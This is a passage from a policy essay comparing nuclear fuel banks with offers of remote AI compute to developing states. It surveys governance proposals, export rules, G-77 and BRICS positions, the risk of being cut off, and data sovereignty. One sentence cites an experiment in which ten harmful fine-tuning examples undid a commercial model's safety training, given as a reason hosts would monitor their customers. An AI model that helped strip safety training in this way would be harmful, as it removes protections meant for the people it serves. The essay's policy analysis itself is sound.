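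The chip limit would let an unmonitored owner train small models but make it hard to get anywhere near the prohibited level of training. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Sixteen of them, running at half that rate, would do 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues suggest attracting countries with benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and pressing them with economic sanctions if the benefits are not enough. This is the closest proposal in the literature to offering computing power in exchange for restraint. A member could still have large data centres, under inspection, and use them to run existing AI systems, but it would give up secrecy and large-scale training.

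The restraint would also apply to the United States and China. In that respect the draft is closer to ElBaradei's plan for enrichment than to Bush's offer. Control over the agreement would be much less equal, because the United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, which could later admit others with significant power or leverage over AI development.

The table sets out the exchange in each of the main proposals.

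| Proposal | What a state would get | What it would have to accept | Could it build its own capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Imports of the most advanced chips | Domestic regulation, chip tracking, international safeguards | Yes |
| Governed compute pools (Gomes) | Use of shared compute | Verification of large training runs | Yes |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (*International Institutions for Advanced AI*) | Use of the body's safe technology | Stricter regulation or limits on military AI | Yes |
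| Joint-laboratory treaties (reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues) | A part in joint research, perhaps a share of its results | No national training above a set limit | Yes, but not for the largest training runs |
| Halt on superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | AI infrastructure for permitted uses, security benefits | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, inspection of all but small clusters | Yes, under monitoring and below the training limit |

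None of these would give selected states remote compute in return for a promise not to build data centres. The last two would restrict how any state could use its computing capacity, and a government that wanted to train frontier models might see little difference between those restrictions and a promise not to build.

One reason for the gap may be that chip suppliers need a promise of restraint less than nuclear fuel suppliers did. Brazil developed its own centrifuges and could enrich uranium without the exporters' approval. Most countries have to import chips to build AI capacity, so the exporting governments can limit it by withholding licences. Those governments would have more reason to offer something in return for a promise if many countries could make competitive chips or buy them from a rival supplier.

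### What governments have done about exports

The United States has attached conditions to chip exports for years. Under its Validated End User programme, which began in 2007, approved foreign buyers can import certain sensitive goods without a separate licence for each shipment if they accept monitoring and commit to permitted uses. The programme initially covered buyers in China.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended this approach to advanced chips worldwide. Gomes describes a system with tiers of countries, a presumption in favour of licences for qualifying destinations, and approved status for some data centres. The rule also capped the cumulative computing power that companies could supply to particular countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

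Those caps came closer to limiting national capacity than anything in the Secure Chips Agreement. But the United States set them unilaterally. An importing country did not have to commit to stopping at the cap, and it got no guaranteed supply of remote compute to make up for the chips it couldn't buy. The caps were closer to Bush's proposed export ban than to his offer of nuclear fuel.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell two restricted chips, the H20 and the MI308, to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. The arrangement did nothing to stop Chinese buyers from adding to their own computing capacity.

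By then the US government was also promoting exports. Dennis and colleagues report that Trump administration officials saw expanding access to American AI abroad as a way to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. The same month China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. In these announcements, neither government asked recipients to forgo building their own computing capacity. Both have a reason not to ask, since they are competing for customers and a buyer who dislikes one side's terms may be able to turn to the other.

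### Public compute

Some governments already share compute for research and other public purposes without asking for national policy commitments in return. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) names the US National AI Research Resource, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme and Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure as models. It recommends creating or expanding such facilities with an explicit mandate to serve developing countries, and having development banks and donors help pay for access. It also mentions newer initiatives, including the International Computation and AI Network.

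So far, the UN has mostly offered advice and discussion. In 2024, its AI Advisory Body called for wider sharing of AI's benefits, citing development and self-determination, and member states agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the dialogue could work out how benefit sharing should operate. In December 2025, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, still warned that AI development risked excluding billions of people from its benefits.

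Any conditions on access to public compute apply to the project that will use it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* recommends published eligibility criteria, independent review and priority for work in the public interest. A government could still build a data centre at home while one of its ministries used a shared cluster to adapt a language model for the country's health service.

The recommendations also include open standards and "portable workloads", meaning that users should be able to move their programs and data to another host without rebuilding them. This would make an interruption less damaging and give the host less power over its users. But it would help only if another host had enough spare chips and was willing to take new users. A state cut off by its nuclear fuel supplier faces the same difficulty in finding a replacement.

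## Would offers of remote computing meet the same resistance?

Developing states would probably welcome remote access to AI chips if it came without conditions. If they had to forgo their own computing capacity to get it, they would probably resist more strongly than they resisted the fuel banks, whose final terms required no state to give up enrichment. No government appears to have publicly made the second kind of offer, so both predictions are inferences from what developing states have said about AI since 2025 and from how well each objection to the fuel banks applies to computing.

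### What developing states say they want from AI

The G-77's recent statements on AI resemble its old ones on enrichment. In New York on 8 May 2026, the Group of 77 (2026) told a preparatory meeting for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that developing countries "must not remain mere consumers of AI technologies". It asked for technology transfer and "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory" access to computing, data and models. It also wanted closer scrutiny of measures that "impose undue constraints" on access to knowledge. The NPT review conference was meeting in the same city that month, and an early draft of its outcome document used the phrase "undue constraints" about nuclear cooperation. The phrase is common in UN diplomacy, so the overlap may show only a shared vocabulary.

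Delegations from 163 countries attended the dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Group of 77 (2026) predicted there that the next divide would be about "the capacity to shape technology" and not simply about access. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw views converging on a similar point. Their abstract, in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, calls for building "capacity, not access alone". Their summary is not binding, but it suggests that many governments would see access alone as half of what they had asked for.

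BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, went further in July 2025, when its leaders declared that all countries "have the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI" and supported each country's right to "foster technological autonomy". Its members include Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, three of the four main objectors to the fuel banks, as well as India, China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration is the closest thing in AI diplomacy to Article IV of the NPT, but it is a political statement by one group, covers only non-military AI, and puts no duty on suppliers. In September 2026 the leaders promised to implement the declaration and called for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). In practice, most members might rely on China for such an ecosystem.

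The Non-Aligned Movement's position is harder to determine. Lokmat Times' *Kirti Vardhan Singh calls for fair global practices* (2025) reports that an Indian minister urged members to push together for "technological inclusivity" at the movement's ministerial meeting in Kampala in October 2025. That phrase could mean access, capacity or both, and it was one member's request.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India had 38,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, under its national AI programme and would add 24,000 within six months (transcript in Digital Watch, *Leaders’ Plenary*, 2026). He gave no budget. His technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed that the summit had produced more than 250 billion dollars in infrastructure investment commitments (NewsX, 2026), but that money has not necessarily been spent. India rents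 its chips cheaply to start-ups, so those firms already depend on remote access, but their own government controls it.

President Lula of Brazil told the same summit that when a few control the algorithms and digital infrastructure, this leads to domination, not innovation. He named "the use of atoms" among earlier technologies that could do great good or great harm. He also said Brazil's Congress was discussing a policy to attract investment in data centres, so Brazil wants at least some of the computers on its own soil.

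The summit's declaration was much milder. It recognises the importance of affordable access to the resources that would let all countries "develop, adopt and deploy AI", and it takes note of a voluntary, non-binding charter on spreading those resources. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsing the declaration, including the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Of the eight states that voted against Russia's fuel reserve in 2009, Brazil, Cuba and Egypt endorsed the declaration, while Argentina, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela are not on the list. Because the text was mild enough for both the United States and China to accept, a state's position on it is little guide to how that state would respond to a real offer.

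Group statements are also an uncertain guide to what individual governments will do. Some non-aligned states voted for the IAEA's fuel bank in 2010 despite the group's objections. The statements on AI show which arguments governments would use against remote computing, but some of those governments would still accept it.

### What happens on the day of a cut-off

A worked comparison shows how much more exposed a compute customer would be. The figures are assumptions chosen to be simple.

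Suppose a state refuels its only reactor every twelve months and keeps no spare fuel on site. If its supplier stops deliveries on a random day, the reactor can run for another six months on average before the next planned refuelling. If the state had stored one reload, the reactor could run for eighteen months on average.

Suppose a state rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips abroad for a 90-day training run. At half their top speed, they would do about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. On day 60, the host's government orders the company providing the chips to stop, and training ends that day. If the state has been downloading copies of the half-trained model, it keeps two months of work, but finishing the remaining 30 days of training on 500 similar chips at home would take 600 days.

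The same state might also rent 2,000 chips to run finished models for its hospitals and tax offices. Those services would stop at once too. If the state had copies of the models, its 500 chips could keep a quarter of the work going, provided it used them for nothing else. If it had access only through an API, it would have no copies and would have to switch to another model.

The fuel customer has more warning, but the compute customer might recover faster. A new fuel supplier has to make assemblies that fit the reactor and get a regulator to accept them. A new host with spare chips could restart a training run within days or weeks, if the user had built its software to run elsewhere. But it would be difficult to find a host that the first host's government cannot influence. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), whom Gomes cites, counted 49 cloud regions with GPUs in China and the United States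 together, and 52 in the rest of the world. American or Chinese companies may also own many of those 52.

It is also harder in computing than in nuclear power for a state to give up national capacity and still be insured against a cut-off. A state can store finished fuel for years without being able to enrich uranium, but to keep its AI services running through a cut-off it needs working chips at home, which are themselves national capacity. An offer that banned all such chips would therefore remove the obvious protection against the host. A cap that allowed a modest reserve would be easier to accept, and a reserve of 500 chips would be too small to train a frontier model in any useful time.

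An international reserve of AI chips, the equivalent of the IAEA's fuel bank, would become outdated within a few years even if no one used it, whereas uranium hexafluoride keeps for many years in its cylinders. It would make more sense to let researchers use the reserve every day and ask them to free up capacity when a state loses its supplier.

### Which of the old objections still apply?

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common and often criticised. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is general-purpose, mostly digital and hard to detect, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that these differences can be useful, because we also learn something when we find that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair defence as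 long as someone checks each difference separately.

**Dependence.** The G-77 complained that fuel banks would discourage states from building their own fuel cycles. Remote compute could discourage national capacity more, because it would compete with that capacity every day, while fuel banks are meant for emergencies. A ministry that can rent chips cheaply will find it hard to justify a data centre, and its engineers will not learn to run one. The South Centre, a research body set up by developing countries, raised this concern in Geneva. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes a risk of "entrenching dependence on external AI solutions".

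Falling prices do not remove the problem. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. He argues that cheap access only moves the dependence from hardware to the companies that run the platforms. But the objection is much weaker for a country that can't realistically build its own capacity, because its alternative to renting abroad is having almost no computing.

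**Discriminatory labels.** Diplomats argued over whether enrichment was "sensitive". The equivalent word in AI is "frontier", which governments usually define by the number of operations used in training. A fixed limit on operations would favour the leaders, even though it would apply to everybody and a number sounds more neutral than an adjective. They would keep the models they had already trained above the limit, while newcomers would have to stay below it.

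Thresholds can rise over time. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny, which governments intend to raise so that it applies to only a few of the largest systems. A country five years behind the leaders could then do freely what they once did under supervision. Such countries would have much less to complain about than under a permanent ceiling of 10²⁴.

The label would still be easier to attack than the nuclear one. Everyone agrees that a plant that enriches uranium to 5 percent can go on to 90 percent, but there is no similar agreement about which dangerous capabilities a model gains from a given amount of training. BRICS leaders have also warned against using technical standards as barriers to market entry, so they would probably suspect a commercial motive, as South Africa's minerals minister did over nuclear fuel.

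**A usable product.** The G-77 rightly said that a guaranteed supply of uranium did not guarantee a supply of fuel. Raw computing time is not a usable product by itself either. A health ministry with 1,000 rented chips also needs a model, medical records in a usable form and people who know how to adapt the model to those records. In May the G-77 said that developing countries lack high-quality datasets, foundational models and research capabilities, as well as computing.

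This gap is easier to fill than the one in fuel fabrication. Fuel designs are proprietary, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Gomes points to DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025 by a Chinese company that claimed it could rival leading proprietary systems. A country without many GPUs can adapt a smaller open-weight model and run it on ordinary servers. It would then mostly lack data and staff, and a supplier could include training in its offer. Selling access to a finished model would also fill the gap, but the customer could not inspect or keep the model.

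To draw on a fuel bank, a state has to show that its normal supply has been disrupted. Remote access is the normal supply, so the customer can start work without anyone approving an emergency. The dispute is instead over who may switch the service off. A government that wanted to punish a customer could blame the interruption on maintenance, a chip shortage or a security problem, much as a fuel supplier could cite commercial reasons.

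A contract could require 90 days' notice of any suspension, except where an independent panel found evidence of serious misuse. A determined host government could still break the contract, but if it complied, the customer would have time to move its work, just as the fuel already in the core gives a reactor operator time to respond to a cutoff.

A state is ineligible for the fuel banks while the IAEA's Board is considering an open safeguards issue about it. Developing states disliked that rule, but they knew which body would apply it and had seats there. AI has no equivalent body, and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would need a new agency to certify importers. "Chips for Peace", a framework by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz describes, would combine domestic regulation with wide sharing of benefits and would restrict supplies for states that did not join.

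Such rules could exclude countries that have done nothing wrong. A government with no AI regulator and few people to staff one might fail certification because it is poor. The G-77 made a similar point in July, when it accepted the need for safe and transparent AI but said that principles needed "concrete support" so that all countries could apply them. Suppliers could answer this complaint by paying for the regulator as well as the chips, but they might then face another objection.

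In 2010 the G-77 objected to a "donor-driven" bank and to private money from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In July 2026 it asked for donors, calling for "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building to be put into practice. The group evidently minds donations less when they pay for something it wants, as in 2009, when it was content for donors to fund nuclear security.

It still wants member states at the centre of decisions and calls the UN the most legitimate forum. But the UN dialogue owns no chips and cannot order anyone to supply them. The fuel banks needed a majority on the IAEA's Board, so Brazil and South Africa had a vote and some chance to delay them. A supplier of compute can make its offer to one country at a time. Objecting states would therefore have a stronger grievance about procedure than in 2009, but much less power to obstruct.

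### The host can see the customer's data

Remote computing raises an objection about data that suppliers did not face with the fuel banks. A government can buy uranium without revealing anything about its citizens, but to use remote computing it must send its data to the host's machines. Governments will want to use it on medical records, tax returns and court files.

Leaders have already raised concerns about control of data. Lula complained in Delhi that a few conglomerates were taking data from citizens, companies and public bodies without giving back comparable value or income. Modi's first proposal at the summit was a framework for training data that respects data sovereignty. The South Centre warned that developing countries could come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data, so that a country might supply the data and then pay to use the systems.

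The host may also have a legitimate reason to monitor its customers. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, were enough to undo the safety training of a commercial model. A host that allows customers to adapt models cannot catch this kind of misuse unless it checks what they are doing, so the more seriously it takes safety, the more closely it will want to monitor them.

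Confidential computing can ease the conflict by protecting the customer's data while the chip processes them, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read them. The customer still has to trust the chip's maker, and the host can no longer see misuse. Some other party, perhaps a regulator in the customer's country, would then have to check for it.

A host can also shape the answers a model gives, whereas no fuel supplier ever had such influence over the electricity. If a school system uses a foreign model through an API, the company that trained it decides what the model will refuse to discuss and how well it handles local languages. The G-77 said in May that systems trained mainly on a few languages could contribute to "cultural homogenization".

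This is probably the strongest objection to remote access, but people use it anyway. Gomes notes that in most countries outside the main computing centres, the practical choice is between running limited models on ordinary servers and sending data abroad. Many choose to send the data. A government might accept the risk for weather forecasts but not for police files.

### Reasons to expect less resistance

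No treaty gives states a right to compute, so offers of remote computing could not weaken one. Seven of the eight states that voted against Russia's reserve in 2009 belonged to the NPT. They could point to an article in a binding treaty, and much of their worry was that the reserve would set a precedent for reading that article more narrowly. Brazil or Egypt could cite the BRICS statement, but no supplier outside the group has agreed to it.

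The lack of an established right to develop AI could also make governments more careful. Early agreements on a new subject often become the model for later ones, as the Emirates' 2009 nuclear agreement did. States that hope to establish such a right would have a reason to refuse the first contract that treated it as something to sell.

Most countries also have no frontier capacity to give up and little prospect of getting any. Belfield thought that the largest training run of 2030 might take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, tens of millions of H100-class chips and 5 gigawatts of power. If all 62,000 of India's planned GPUs were H100s, linked in one place and running at half speed, they could repeat GPT-4's training in about a week, but Belfield's 2030 run would take them about 200 years. If India is that far from the frontier, a promise not to train frontier models would not deprive Kenya or Peru of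 anything they could otherwise have had.

Yet Cuba and Malaysia had no power reactors when they voted against Russia's fuel reserve. Governments sometimes defend an option they cannot use, out of loyalty to a group or because they hope to be richer one day. The practical argument will persuade finance ministries more easily than foreign ministries.

The best reason to expect less resistance is that compute would be useful from the first day. The fuel banks backed up a market that already worked, and nobody has drawn on either. A compute agreement would give universities, hospitals and start-ups access to chips within weeks, and these users would lobby their government to keep it. Argentina's nuclear industry opposed the fuel banks partly because it saw only possible losses. Few countries have a domestic AI industry strong enough to mount similar opposition, and many have researchers waiting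 for chips.

### Reasons to expect more

Enrichment is one step in making fuel for one way of generating electricity, whereas banks, farms, armies, ministries and laboratories all use computing power. A government that renounced national computing capacity would be making a commitment that affects most of its future economy, without knowing what AI will be able to do in ten years.

A state that agreed to limit its large data centres would also be limiting what its armed forces could use, because the same data centre can serve both civilian and military purposes. The BRICS leaders confined their statement to civilian AI, presumably to keep their freedom over military uses.

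The most important difference is that states have not agreed never to build a particular kind of AI system. Brazil and Egypt had already promised not to build nuclear weapons when they joined the NPT. Suppliers who asked them to do without enrichment could at least describe this as a further step away from weapons the two countries had renounced. A supplier of remote computing would have to explain why another country should give up the means to make something that the supplier is making itself.

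Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), as reported by Hatz, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the NPT succeeded two decades later because both superpowers had by then become vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the spread of weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until those powers agree on what stability would look like. The NPT also included a promise of disarmament by the states that kept their weapons, but no supplier of compute has offered anything comparable.

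### Who would accept, and on what terms?

The table gives predictions for three possible offers. These are inferences from the record on fuel and the statements on AI, and they are less certain towards the right, where the offer has no precedent.

| | Access with no condition | Access for leaving the largest training runs to others | Access for building no large data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes, alongside its own chips | No, unless the leading states accept the same limit | No |
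| Brazil | Yes, with safeguards for data | No, unless the limit is universal | No |
| South Africa | Yes | Only through a UN process | No |
| Egypt | Yes | Perhaps, if its neighbours are bound too | Probably not |
| Saudi Arabia and the Emirates | Yes, but they would rather buy chips | Perhaps, for a high price | No |
| Smaller importers such as Chile and Kenya | Yes | Probably | Some would, with strong guarantees |

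India is the most likely to refuse. It has chips and a public programme, and in 2010 it said it wanted to take part in fuel assurances as a supplier. It would probably ask to be a supplier of computing too. Brazil might present its refusal as a matter of principle and then negotiate an exception, as it did with the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Egypt spent years refusing new nuclear obligations because Israel stayed outside the NPT, and it could make the same argument about AI.

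The Gulf states are the most uncertain case. The Emirates gave up enrichment in return for American nuclear cooperation, so it is willing to give up some freedom for something valuable. But it could import nuclear fuel without losing its place in the energy business. Belfield also names both Gulf states among the chip buyers who might resent being told what they may have. The Emirates would surely also want terms no worse than its neighbours get, as its nuclear agreement provides, especially now that Saudi Arabia has obtained a better nuclear deal.

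In 2009 Chile said it needed access to nuclear energy but not a programme of its own, and a small country could say the same about frontier models. It would lose little by agreeing to rely on remote access, which would help it more than a data centre full of ageing chips. But a ban on all large data centres would make it wholly dependent on its host, and the cut-off example shows how quickly it could lose access.

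Kazakhstan might prefer to host a computing reserve. It stores the IAEA's uranium. At Delhi, according to Digital Watch's summary, it presented plans for a low-priced computing hub and invited foreign partners to use it. A reserve there would at least be outside the two countries that own most of the world's AI chips.

Reciprocity would change more states' answers than any other concession. If the United States and China accepted the same limit on training, under the same inspections, India and Brazil would lose their best argument, and the exchange would rest on an agreed prohibition. Without reciprocity, suppliers could still make a conditional offer less objectionable. They could let customers keep a reserve of chips at home and copies of every model they train, and they could agree not to suspend service unless an independent body approved it.

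Suppliers could also put the machines in the customer's country. A foreign-run data centre in Brazil would resemble the American-run enrichment plant that is one option for Saudi Arabia. Brazilian law would apply to the building and the data, though the operator might still be able to disable the chips from abroad. Shared ownership is another possibility, and a state that owns part of the machines may trust the host more. Science academies from the BRICS countries discussed shared AI infrastructure in June 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026 on AI for sustainable development* (2026).

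A time limit might also help, as the IAEA's experts suggested for enrichment in 2005. A five-year limit on large training runs would cover more than one generation of chips, and a government could present it at home as part of a purchase rather than a concession. Iran was willing to pause most enrichment for several years but would not give up its claimed right to resume, and a government that hopes to develop its own AI may well take the same position.
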